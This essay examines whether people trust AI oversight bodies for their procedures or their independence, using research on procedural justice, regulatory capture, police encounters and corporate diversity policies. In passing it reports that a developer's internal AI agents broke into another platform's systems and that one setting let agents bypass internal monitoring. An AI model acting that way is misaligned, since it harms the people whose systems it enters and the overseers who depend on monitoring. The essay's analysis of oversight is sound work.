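# Whether AI oversight bodies are trusted for their procedures or for their independence

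## Trust, procedure, independence and capture

An AI oversight body checks whether a company that builds AI is managing the dangers of its products and practices. Some companies have set up such bodies on their own boards, outside groups test and audit AI systems, and in 2026 several US states passed laws on who may do this work. An overseer is any body of this kind, in AI or elsewhere, including board committees, auditors, outside reviewers and regulators.

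The overseers within OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, include OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine developers from outside and, at times in 2026, from inside their offices. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews state laws, including one in Illinois that requires yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 and one in California that offers verifiers an official designation, though no developer has to hire them.

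Outsiders can follow much of an overseer's procedure through its hearings, charter, published reports, stated reasons and complaint channels. Its independence is harder to see. An independent overseer can reach and enforce a conclusion that the overseen company dislikes without losing pay, access or office. That ability shows only when the two sides disagree, which they usually do in private. The published minutes of a committee that has approved every product would read the same whether it found nothing wrong or knew that an objection would end its mandate.

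Most of the facts that would show whether an AI overseer is independent are confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. They think more openness would be of limited help, because many details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Most people must therefore judge an overseer by its procedure or form no view. Employees of an AI company are better placed, since they may see whether managers heed or ignore the overseer. Whether either group trusts an overseer more when it is actually independent is an empirical question, but some terms must be defined first.

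### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from what it decides. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes. As Bobocel and Gosse recount in *Procedural Justice*, a history of the field, Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, a disputant's control over the evidence and arguments, from outcome control, which is control over the verdict. Disputants preferred procedures that gave them process control, even when a third party had sole control over the verdict, and they thought those procedures fairer. Experimenters have repeated this finding many times. Robert Folger later called process control "voice", the chance to state one's view to the decision-maker whether or not it affects the decision.

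In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, who studied how groups divide resources, proposed six rules by which people might judge a procedure. The authority should treat people consistently, keep self-interest and preconceptions out of the decision, use accurate information, provide a way to correct mistakes, represent the concerns of everyone affected, and respect prevailing ethical standards. Leventhal was largely speculating, but later studies supported the list.

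Thibaut, Walker and Leventhal assumed that people want a fair procedure because it improves their chances of a fair result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people also see a procedure as a sign of their standing in a group, and so value fair treatment for itself. Tyler later said that people look for neutrality, reason to trust the authority's intentions, and recognition of their standing. The two explanations predict different responses to a powerless or captured overseer. People who value a hearing only as a means to better decisions should lose interest in one that never changes anything, while those who value it as a mark of respect could go on trusting the overseer for years. Lind and Tyler thought people probably have both motives in the same situations.

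A New Jersey court programme suggests how strongly people can prefer a hearing. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, recalls that in the 1980s the state sent car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to compulsory but non-binding arbitration, hoping to save court time. Few of these cases had ever gone to trial, but people who would have settled privately took the hearing instead, and private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money. MacCoun also warns, from this literature, that people who care so much about process can be manipulated through it. *Perceived Fairness and Regulatory Policy*, an OECD working paper, concludes from a review of studies that simulated fairness tends to provoke very negative reactions when people discover the true process, which gives some protection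 against manipulation, but only after they discover it.

These findings apply less well to AI oversight, because a litigant is party to a decision, whereas most people who read about an AI auditor have no case before it and no opportunity to voice their views. Perceived fairness is also hard to measure separately from perceived independence. Leventhal's rule against self-interest and Tyler's neutrality both concern bias, so a person who calls a procedure fair may already have concluded that the authority is independent. A survey that finds trust rising with procedural justice therefore does not establish whether respondents ignored independence or inferred it.

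### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) build on this distinction in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote about people using AI models, but their definitions fit an overseer with little change. They call trust warranted if trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by making the trusted thing less trustworthy, keeping everything else the same, and measuring whether trust falls.

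Their example is a program with a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models, so the two are correlated. But a user who trusts the program because of its interface would still trust it if someone secretly broke the model, so that trust is unwarranted even while the model works. An overseer's charter and hearings can inspire the same kind of unwarranted trust.

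*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which only has to match the level of trustworthiness. Warranted trust in an overseer must also rise and fall because the overseer's reliability does. If everyone trusted any AI auditor that published a report, and every auditor happened to be honest that year, the trust would be appropriate but unwarranted, since it would not fall when an auditor became dishonest.

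Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust is always trust to do a particular thing, which they call a contract, and that any discussion of trust should make the contract explicit. For example, people may be right to trust a company's safety committee to meet every quarter and publish a summary, but wrong to trust it to stop a launch.

### What independence consists of

An overseer's independence depends largely on who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see, who can dismiss it and whether it can block anything. AI evaluators are weak on most of these. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or when it commissions and pays for them, so the developer controls the terms either way. Access can be inadequate even in a serious inquiry. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal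 AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could neither query the model involved nor directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Under the scheme that Charnock and colleagues recommend, evaluators could not order a stop themselves. They would take serious concerns to the developer's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

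Financial auditors have faced these problems for much longer. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, the International Federation of Accountants' guide to the profession's ethics code, gives the example of a chief executive who threatens to fire the audit firm if it needs extra time to examine overseas transactions. The code groups such dangers as self-interest, self-review (checking work that one's own firm helped to produce), advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. It also requires auditors to have both independence of mind, meaning judgement free from influence, and independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed third party would consider the auditor independent.

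Rules can protect independence in appearance more easily than independence of mind. A rule can forbid an auditor to hold shares in a client, or require an evaluator to wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators, many of whom share friends, professional networks and opinions about which risks matter with the staff of the companies they assess. Rules on shareholdings and job changes would mostly fail to address this problem.

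### What capture is

A captured overseer systematically makes decisions that serve the party it oversees instead of the people it exists to protect. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which operates primarily for the industry's benefit. The article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler reasoned that an industry with enough political power will often prefer barriers against new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

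Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that Stigler set far too low a standard of proof by inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. An industry may also gain by coincidence, through an agency's mistakes, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They therefore count regulation as captured only if it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They require anyone who alleges capture to provide a falsifiable account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence of deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

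Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider probably the closest American case, does not clearly meet that standard. They are equally strict about a letter that writers on capture have quoted for generations. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would grow friendlier to the railroads as it aged. The letter clearly describes an overseer whose value to the industry lies in its visible procedure. But it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and Carpenter and Moss note that it gives no direct evidence of what the commission went on to do.

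Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or completely replacing both it and the agency. An AI auditor that is lenient with its client but still finds some real faults may be worth keeping, though its reports deserve less weight.

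The company's intent matters a great deal for blame, but less for deciding how far to trust an overseer. A reviewer who has come to think like the company misleads the public as badly as one the company has bought. The broader sense of capture, systematic service to the overseen party from any cause, is therefore the useful one for questions of trust. Applying it still requires a benchmark for what the overseer should have done. In a later piece for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested reading the public interest from statutes. But a company's safety committee may be governed by a charter rather than a statute, and the company may have written that charter itself.

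### Separating the effect of procedure from that of independence

Visible procedure and independence can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Independent overseer | Captured overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Full visible procedure** | Reliable, and outsiders have something to go on | Unreliable, but outsiders see the same charters, hearings and reports |
| **Little visible procedure** | Reliable, but outsiders may distrust it for lack of evidence | Unreliable, and outsiders have little reason to think otherwise |

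An independent reviewer whose contract forbids publication has independence without good procedure, and the distrust this causes is a real drawback. Good procedure without independence is the dangerous combination, because it makes the public less watchful. Studies also need to examine this combination, because when a body has both qualities or neither, a person who responds only to procedure and a person who responds only to independence give the same answer.

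Let T stand for the average level of trust in each combination. The procedure effect is the change in T when an overseer gains full procedure and its independence stays the same. The independence effect is the change in T when an overseer gains independence and its procedure stays the same. Now suppose a researcher compares a respected regulator that is independent and holds open hearings with a despised one that is captured and publishes nothing. The gap in trust between them is the sum of both effects:

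T(full, independent) − T(little, captured) = [T(full, independent) − T(full, captured)] + [T(full, captured) − T(little, captured)]

The first bracket is the independence effect and the second is the procedure effect. A 30-point gap could come entirely from either, and more polling on the same two regulators would not show how much each contributes. Field studies often face this problem, and MacCoun accepts that they are more realistic but leave more uncertainty about causes.

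Experiments can hold one factor constant, but an experimenter who tells participants that a company pays its auditor reveals a dependence that is mostly hidden in ordinary life. The result shows how people respond to information about independence. The test that Jacovi and colleagues propose instead requires changing actual trustworthiness and then measuring trust again. For overseers, the closest equivalent is usually a case in which the truth came out later, which lets researchers compare what people believed beforehand with the facts.

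### When procedure is good evidence

Someone who cares only about independence may still be sensible to look at procedure, if independent overseers are more likely to have it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

P(independent | full procedure) = P(full | independent) × P(independent) ÷ [P(full | independent) × P(independent) + P(full | captured) × P(captured)]

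In a hypothetical group of 200 overseers, half are independent and half are captured, and 95% of the independent ones show full procedure. If 80% of the captured ones do too, an observer sees 95 independent and 80 captured overseers that look alike. The chance that any one of them is independent is 95 in 175, or 54%, barely above the initial 50%. If only 20% of the captured overseers can show full procedure, the chance rises to 95 in 115, or 83%. The difference comes entirely from how many captured overseers show full procedure, because the independent ones behave the same way in both cases.

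The absence of a procedure, such as a charter or a published report, is more informative than its presence. When 80% of captured overseers have full procedure, 5 independent overseers and 20 captured ones lack it, so an observer who finds it missing should lower their belief that the overseer is independent from 50% to 20%. Finding full procedure should barely change that belief.

Relying on procedure is therefore reasonable where captured overseers would find it hard to imitate, and some parts of a procedure are much harder to imitate than others. A charter and an announcement that a review took place are both easy to produce. Charnock and colleagues warn that an announcement without findings could create a false sense of security if people read the developer's participation as proof of good practice. Legal requirements can also weaken the evidence. Once every large developer in Illinois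 must have a yearly audit, having one will no longer distinguish one developer from another, however useful the audits are.

Publishing unfavourable findings is some evidence that an overseer has not been captured, because a captured one would tend to withhold them. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. A reviewer that served the company would have had reason to leave that out. The evidence is still imperfect, since a company could allow minor criticisms to be published and block serious ones. Charnock and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers are more willing to commission a review when they expect good news. Published reports would then look too favourable even if every reviewer were honest.

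## Being heard without influence: the voice experiments and a police study

A captured overseer can listen politely to objections it will never act on. It could keep people's trust if they value a hearing for the respect it shows them, and not just for the chance to influence the decision. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a hearing in this way by letting some speak only after the decision was final.

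### Voice after the decision

In an experiment MacCoun describes, students did a simulated job in which the experimenter set their workload. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group had no chance to say what workload they thought reasonable. With the second, the experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, asked for opinions, and then announced a final schedule closer to what the students wanted. With the third, he announced the schedule as final but invited comments. After hearing them, he repeated his original decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

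Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, and students who never spoke rated it least fair. Those who spoke after the decision fell in between, but still rated it significantly fairer than those who never spoke. Neither of these two groups could change the decision, so being heard must itself have raised the ratings. The gap between speaking before and speaking after is harder to interpret, because the students who spoke before also saw the experimenter make a concession. Still, it suggests that having influence, or seeing signs of it, raises fairness ratings more than being heard alone does.

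The experimenter told the students that their comments would have no effect. Lind and his colleagues reasoned that voice would be even more likely to raise perceived fairness when a decision-maker hides this, which they thought was more common in real life than announcing it. A company could easily do the same by consulting staff about the safety of a launch without telling them that the date is already fixed. But the students were rating one decision about their own workload in a single session, so the experiment does not show how they would have felt after several hearings that changed nothing.

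*When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* describes two laboratory experiments in which people reacted worse to giving their views after a decision than before it, but only when the leader was confident.

### Why an ineffective hearing raises ratings

Lind and Tyler's group-value model, which treats procedure as a sign of a person's standing, fits the result well. An authority that asks for someone's opinion treats that person as a member who counts, whatever it then decides. MacCoun lists other findings that support the model. Procedure affects people more when they identify strongly with the group, when the authority belongs to it, and when they score high on a scale of the need to belong. Huo and colleagues surveyed union members about conflicts with their supervisors and found that those who thought the procedure fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's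 decision. The exception was members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.

Lind later developed fairness heuristic theory with the psychologist Kees van den Bos. The theory starts from the risk that people will be exploited when they leave decisions to others. They want to know whether the authority is trustworthy but often have no direct evidence, so they judge it by whatever they learn about its fairness. Information about the procedure can stand in for missing information about outcomes, and vice versa. Procedure should therefore matter less to people who already know whether the authority is trustworthy. In 1998, Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind found that voice did have a weaker effect on participants who knew this. The effect also shrank when participants learned the outcome before the procedure. MacCoun cautions that most direct tests took place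 in laboratories, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise elsewhere.

The two theories have similar implications for most outsiders but opposing ones for an AI company's employees. Outsiders rarely know whether an AI overseer is independent, so fairness heuristic theory implies that they will judge it mainly by its procedure. Employees may identify strongly with the company, and under the group-value model this should make an internal hearing more persuasive to them. But they may also know how managers treated the last objection, which should weaken the effect under fairness heuristic theory. No experiment described here tested people in their position.

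In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) defend an older explanation, that having voice makes people think they will get what they want. The 1990 experiment does not entirely rule out something similar. Students who spoke after the final decision had no control over it, but they reported more control than students who never spoke. Lind and his colleagues suggested that people may mistakenly believe they have control and so judge a plainly unfair procedure to be fair. This illusion should weaken as more objections are ignored.

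### A cheap way to pacify people

MacCoun worries that authorities can use dignity, respect and voice to win people over inexpensively and distract them from unfair outcomes. He describes a settlement conference, attended by one of his collaborators, where the lawyers had agreed on terms. The plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse them because she wanted a proper hearing, so the judge dressed for court, had her take the witness stand in an otherwise empty courtroom, and listened to her account. She then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make clients' meetings with adjusters more formal, hoping that fewer clients would contest their claims.

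These anecdotes show that people in authority have thought of using procedure this way, but not how often it works. The plaintiff may also have received a good settlement. Cohen argued more generally in 1985 that, because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may offer employees a limited part in decisions as a way to secure their loyalty. An AI company that consults its staff about safety could do the same.

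Critics often describe the danger as "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's ignorance of how the system they live under works. MacCoun notes that many scholars are uneasy with the term because it implies that scholars understand ordinary people's lives better than those people do. He thinks researchers can avoid this problem by comparing what a procedure leads people to believe about a decision with how the authority actually reaches it, without having to judge whether the decision was just.

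Even so, it can be hard to tell what people want from a procedure. Tyler, Huo and Lind reported in 1999 that before a decision people preferred the procedure they expected to bring them the best outcome, but afterwards they judged a procedure by how well it had treated them. A poll asking which kind of AI overseer people would choose might therefore show more concern with results than a poll about an overseer that has already ruled.

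### When empty voice backfires

Robert Folger, who gave voice its name, also identified that people who speak and still receive a poor outcome can resent it more than people who never had a say. He called this the frustration effect. It can happen when people notice that the hearing was a sham, or learn that others also consider the outcome unfair. Folger's later theory may explain why. As MacCoun summarises it, people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. A hearing invites them to describe the better outcome in detail. If they then discover that nobody considered it, they also lose the justification for the outcome they received.

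Voice does not usually backfire. MacCoun cites Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review of 45 studies, which found that fair procedure typically affects people most when their outcomes are bad. These are the people a captured overseer would most need to pacify with a sham hearing. The frustration effect is therefore a weak safeguard against such an overseer. It depends on someone finding out that the hearings are a sham, and people who raise objections separately may never learn that all of them failed.

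People who lose can also doubt that they were sincerely listened to, even when they were. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and colleagues found that citizens gave politicians more credit for listening and explaining than for following majority opinion, as long as they believed the politicians had paid attention. Opponents of the policy found it hard to believe that the politicians had. An honest overseer that considers an objection and rejects it for good reasons may therefore get little credit from the objector.

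### How much procedure matters beside the outcome

Advocates of procedural justice can point to large effects outside the laboratory. Lind and three colleagues studied litigants in compulsory but non-binding arbitration in US federal courts in nine states. MacCoun reports that the litigants' decisions to accept the award were more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was than to the size of the award. On a common scale, the standardised coefficients were 0.47 for perceived fairness and 0.20 for award size.

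But the 0.47 measures the effect of a litigant's opinion of the procedure, which may depend on the result. Someone who has won may call a mediocre hearing fair. To find out what a change in procedure achieves, a researcher has to change the procedure itself. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that changed the procedure experimentally. Only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

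They then ran 27 experiments of their own in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. In 18 of them, participants read about a public decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, an average of $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. After a discussion that usually lasted about twenty minutes, each class reached its decision by a randomly assigned procedure. In every experiment, the researchers first recorded which outcome participants wanted, and afterwards asked them how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

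A procedure can affect acceptance by making the process seem fairer, or directly. A favourable outcome can do the same. One experiment compared a referendum on religious symbols with a decision by expert administrators, among 312 adults whom the researchers recruited from travellers at Gothenburg's central station. With the explanatory variables on a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation was:

Effect of a referendum = 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 = 0.097

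Effect of a favourable outcome = 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 = 0.397

In each line, the first number is the effect on perceived fairness, 0.378 is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, and the last number before the result is the direct effect on acceptance. Perceived fairness affected acceptance a good deal, as earlier researchers had found. But a favourable outcome also raised perceived fairness, by 0.196, and had a large direct effect on acceptance. Its total effect was about four times that of the referendum.

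The table shows this experiment and three others, including a later one on a representative sample of 1,001 Swedish adults.

| Change in procedure | Participants | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance | Effect of a favourable outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of expert administrators (religious symbols) | 312 adults | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Discussion allowed before an expert decision (class money) | 118 students | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.177 |
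| Neutral vote instead of one the organisers interfered with (class money) | 210 students | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum instead of local council (ban on begging) | 1,001 adults | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.416 |

The experiment with an expert decision most resembles a hearing before an overseer. Students who could discuss the matter first rated the process fairer by about a sixth of the scale but were hardly more willing to accept the decision (the differences of 0.015 and 0.024 were not statistically significant). In the experiment with a biased vote, the organisers made the class vote again in favour of the option that had lost. This lowered both fairness ratings and acceptance, but the interference was open, and people may respond quite differently to an overseer whose dependence is hidden.

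Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of a favourable outcome as about twice that of procedure, but by their estimates the ratio exceeds two to one in 26 of the 27 comparisons. A favourable outcome also significantly raised perceptions of the procedure's fairness in 25 of the 27.

MacCoun had warned a decade earlier against comparing the strength of factors in this way, because a factor's apparent strength depends partly on how much it varies in the study. Winning and losing are about as different as outcomes can be, but a referendum and an elected council are both respectable procedures. A secret tribunal might have lowered acceptance much more. Esaiasson and colleagues also measured willingness to accept a particular decision, not trust in the authority behind it, and they acknowledge that fair procedures may build such trust over time.

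In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) did ask about trust. They told 929 people in Germany that they were testing an AI system that would share out work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. The participants answered questions about their preferences and waited while the system appeared to collect answers from 40 other people. Neither the system nor the other people existed, and the researchers decided at random which two of the four requests each participant would win. They also varied the explanation. Some participants received none, some a short account of the factors considered, and others a technical description with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's supposed preferences.

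A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system, and it raised ratings of the procedure as well as the result. The amount of explanation made no overall difference to any of these measures. Esch and colleagues assessed the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. They had decided beforehand to treat a factor of 0.2 or less as conclusive evidence against an effect, and every factor for explanation was 0.003 or lower. This result should worry AI overseers, because transparency is a large part of what they offer the public. However, the participants were judging an AI system that made decisions about them, not a body that checked it, and they had no way to verify the explanations.

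Everyone in this experiment also had voice without influence, since their answers did not affect what they received. The experiment had no comparison group without voice, so it cannot show whether being asked raised trust. However, people still rated the system lower when they lost, even though they had been asked.

For an AI overseer, the outcome is its ruling, and people may want opposite rulings. An employee who owns company shares may dislike a decision to delay a product, while someone who fears the product may dislike a decision to approve it. Both could judge the same procedure unfair. A rise or fall in trust after a controversial ruling is therefore poor evidence of whether the overseer is independent.

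### Police conduct and citizens' ratings

Experimenters choose the procedures they compare, and participants usually have little else to judge. In *Mirage of Police Reform*, Worden and McLean (2017) studied a real authority by surveying people who had recently had contact with the police in Schenectady and Syracuse, New York. For Schenectady, they also obtained police video of many of the encounters, so they could compare what citizens said about an officer with what the officer had done.

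Trained observers watched the recordings and noted specific acts, which the researchers totaled into separate scores for fair and unfair conduct. Officers earned points for fair conduct by acts such as listening to the citizen's account, seeking further information, explaining a decision, offering comfort or being patient. Acts such as showing disrespect or refusing a request without explanation counted as unfair conduct. Scores for fair conduct ranged from 0 to 15, with an average of 6.99, and scores for unfair conduct ranged from 0 to 12.5, with an average of 0.68. Agreement between observers was reasonably good, at 0.73 for fair conduct and 0.80 for unfair conduct on a measure with a maximum of 1.

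In one encounter that scored 13 for fair conduct and zero for unfair conduct, a tenant wanted the police to remove a guest who had overstayed his welcome. The officer could not remove the guest, who had been there long enough to count as a legal resident. Over six minutes, the officer listened, asked questions, explained the law, sympathised and suggested how to keep the situation from getting worse.

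Worden and McLean then tested how well the observers' scores predicted citizens' own ratings of how fairly the police had treated them. Officers' conduct explained at most 12% of the variation in those ratings, 4% of the variation in whether citizens thought they had got the outcome they deserved, and at most 11% of the variation in their satisfaction. Adding citizens' own fairness ratings to the analysis raised the last figure to 78%. Satisfaction was thus tied much more closely to how fairly people felt the police had treated them than to how the police had behaved. Some of the 78% may arise because people who are pleased with an encounter give high marks on every question about it.

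Unfair conduct lowered citizens' ratings substantially more than fair conduct raised them, and the effect of fair conduct was very small. Citizens rated officers more generously than the observers did, and often gave high ratings to officers who had shown little fair conduct, so better conduct had little room to raise the ratings. Worden and McLean therefore reject the explanation that people simply notice bad treatment more than good. Searches lowered ratings sharply unless the citizen had consented.

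Two cases show how much people's ratings of the police could differ from the conduct that observers recorded. A woman told an officer that she had repeatedly hit her former partner during a fight while holding her child. The officer arrested her, but explained why the law required it, kept the arrest out of her children's sight, let her change her clothes and looked for grounds to charge the man as well. The observers gave him 11 for fair conduct and zero for unfair conduct, yet she rated her treatment very poorly. In the other case, an officer shouted "Yo bro, get over here" at a man who was drinking in the street, and handcuffed him before explaining why. The officer found two daggers and forced the man to his knees. The officer scored 4.5 for fair conduct and 5.5 for unfair conduct, yet the man rated the police highly. The man was drunk and may have remembered little when the survey reached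 him a few weeks later. The outcomes may also have mattered, since the woman faced a night in jail and the man only a ticket.

People's general trust in the police predicted how they rated an encounter, even when the researchers controlled for the officer's conduct. The survey measured this trust after the encounter, so the rating could have influenced the trust. Worden and McLean think the influence ran mostly the other way, because earlier research had found such attitudes to be stable. They also suggest that people fill gaps in their memory with what they already believe about the police. If so, people who trust an authority call its procedures fair in surveys partly because they already trust it.

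People also don't seem to judge the police by whether they follow the law. Worden and McLean cite a 2012 study by Meares and colleagues, the only evidence they knew of on this point. Citizens in that study judged whether officers had acted properly by how fair the procedure seemed, not by whether the officers had met the technical requirements of constitutional law. A member of the public is probably no better able to tell whether an AI auditor has met a technical standard.

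The 12% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which is modest but real. Unfair conduct was too rare in Schenectady for the study to show what happens in a department where it is routine. Observers also make mistakes and people forget, so more accurate measurements might well reveal a stronger link. But these citizens had dealt with the officers face to face. Most people will never meet an AI auditor, so they have even less to go on in judging whether its conduct has improved or worsened.

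### Reforms that people notice

In *Reflections on Police Reform*, the closing chapter of their book, Worden and McLean (2017) conclude that the police can do little to create legitimacy through daily encounters. They think reforms of the whole organisation, such as community policing and stricter policies on the use of force, have probably done more, even where departments implemented them weakly and everyday police work changed little. This is their judgement, and the Schenectady data did not measure it. They also describe more substantial reforms in Cincinnati, where the police department made agreements with the Justice Department and community groups.

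If they are right, an organisation can get almost no credit for treating people better, and more for a policy it barely carries out. An AI overseer might then gain no public trust by testing a company's systems more rigorously, but some by inviting comments that it ignores. The experiments suggest that this gain would often be small, especially among people who dislike the overseer's rulings, and that it could turn into resentment if people found out their comments were ignored. Even a small gain may be attractive, though, when a hearing costs so little. A policy or committee adopted to gain trust in this way is a symbolic structure, which signals compliance whether or not it changes what the organisation does.

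## Diversity policies that made biased companies look fair

Research on workplace discrimination provides some of the most direct evidence on symbolic structures. In the decades after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, American employers adopted anti-discrimination policies, diversity training and grievance procedures, partly to show they were complying. In *Presumed Fair*, Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) tested whether such measures make a company look fair even to people who have seen evidence that it isn't.

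Kaiser and colleagues suspected that people respond to whether a company has a diversity policy, not to whether the policy works. A company with a policy appears to respect women and minorities, so observers may assume that its procedures treat them fairly. Those observers should then find it harder to recognise discrimination and have less patience with anyone who complains of it. The researchers called this an illusion of fairness. All their participants were White, and in three of the six experiments all were White men, so they were mostly judging how a company treated other people.

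### A policy alongside evidence of bias

In the first experiment, 245 White adults read about a fictional investment firm. Some saw its diversity statement, and others saw a similarly worded mission statement that made no commitment to diversity. The researchers also varied what participants learned about promotions. One group saw charts showing that the firm had promoted 28% of its White employees but only 10% of its minority employees. Another saw equal rates of 25%, and a third saw no figures. Everyone then read a mock newspaper article about a Black broker who was suing the firm for discrimination, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the firm's procedures were to minorities.

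The diversity statement raised the firm's average rating from 4.33 to 4.63. Participants rated the firm 5.25 when promotions were equal, 4.35 when they had no promotion figures and 3.88 when promotions were unequal. The difference in ratings between equal and unequal promotions was more than four times the effect of the statement.

It is less clear whether the statement helped the firm when participants could see that its promotions were unequal. Among those participants, its effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), so chance could easily have produced a difference that large. The effect was significant only among people who saw no figures. Kaiser and colleagues rely on the overall effect because they found no sign that it differed between the groups, but the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. If the groups were about equal in size, only some 40 people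 saw each statement alongside the unequal figures. With so few people, a true effect as small as the overall one would reach significance only about one time in six.

Unequal promotions can also have an innocent explanation, such as different qualifications. To rule this out, the second experiment showed 66 White men a list of 20 male and 20 female job applicants, in which each man had a female counterpart with identical credentials. The firm shortlisted seven men and three women. Some participants had read that its managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success", while others had read that it was called "Fostering Employee Success". Men who had read about the women's course rated the firm fairer to women than the other men did (5.65 against 5.05). They were also less likely to say they would side with women who sued it (2.57 against 3.23).

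However, many of these men may not have noticed the bias. On average they remembered about 15 women among the 40 applicants (37.5%) and 3.5 among the ten people on the shortlist (35%), which is almost no disparity. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the men may have misremembered to play down the sexism. The men may also have missed it in a table they saw for two and a half minutes.

The third experiment is more convincing on this point, though it had only 39 participants, all White male students. They examined the records of one man and one woman from each of ten departments. On average, the women matched the men in job level, seniority, education and motivation but earned only 81% as much. The students correctly remembered that the men earned more. Even so, those who had read about the company's diversity policy and training rated the company fairer than the other students did (3.37 against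 2.70) and were less sure that it discriminated (6.85 against 8.53 on a ten-point scale). The policy made them more lenient about a pay gap they had seen, but it did not convince them that the company was innocent, since 6.85 is still closer to "yes" than to "no".

Participants in the other three experiments had only allegations to judge. In the fourth, 61 White men in Seattle read a real newspaper article about women who were suing the drug company Novartis for sex discrimination. One version included a sentence in which the company's lawyer said *Working Mother* magazine had listed Novartis among the 100 best companies for ten years in a row. Men who read that sentence rated the women's case as less valid (4.22 versus 4.87). They also rated Novartis as fairer to women, but this difference was no longer significant (p = 0.12) when the researchers included six men they had excluded for misremembering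 whether the article mentioned the award.

The fifth experiment used the Black broker's lawsuit again, this time with 150 White adults and no promotion figures. Participants who had seen the diversity statement found his claim less valid and liked him less. The researchers recruited 53 White adults with management experience for the sixth experiment and asked them to list what their own employer did to promote either diversity or environmental sustainability. The managers then judged a Black employee's discrimination complaint as if it had arisen at their own company. Those who had listed diversity efforts rated its legitimacy 3.50, against 4.86 for those who had listed environmental efforts.

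Doubting a complaint would be reasonable if employers with diversity programmes discriminated less than others, but Kaiser and colleagues argue that the programmes mostly don't work. They cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who followed more than 700 organisations over 30 years and found that most diversity measures had no relation to the later racial diversity of managers. Diversity training, the most common measure, was followed by a decline in that diversity. Few participants would have known about this research, so they may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a false belief about what such programmes achieve.

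### Women, minorities and diversity awards

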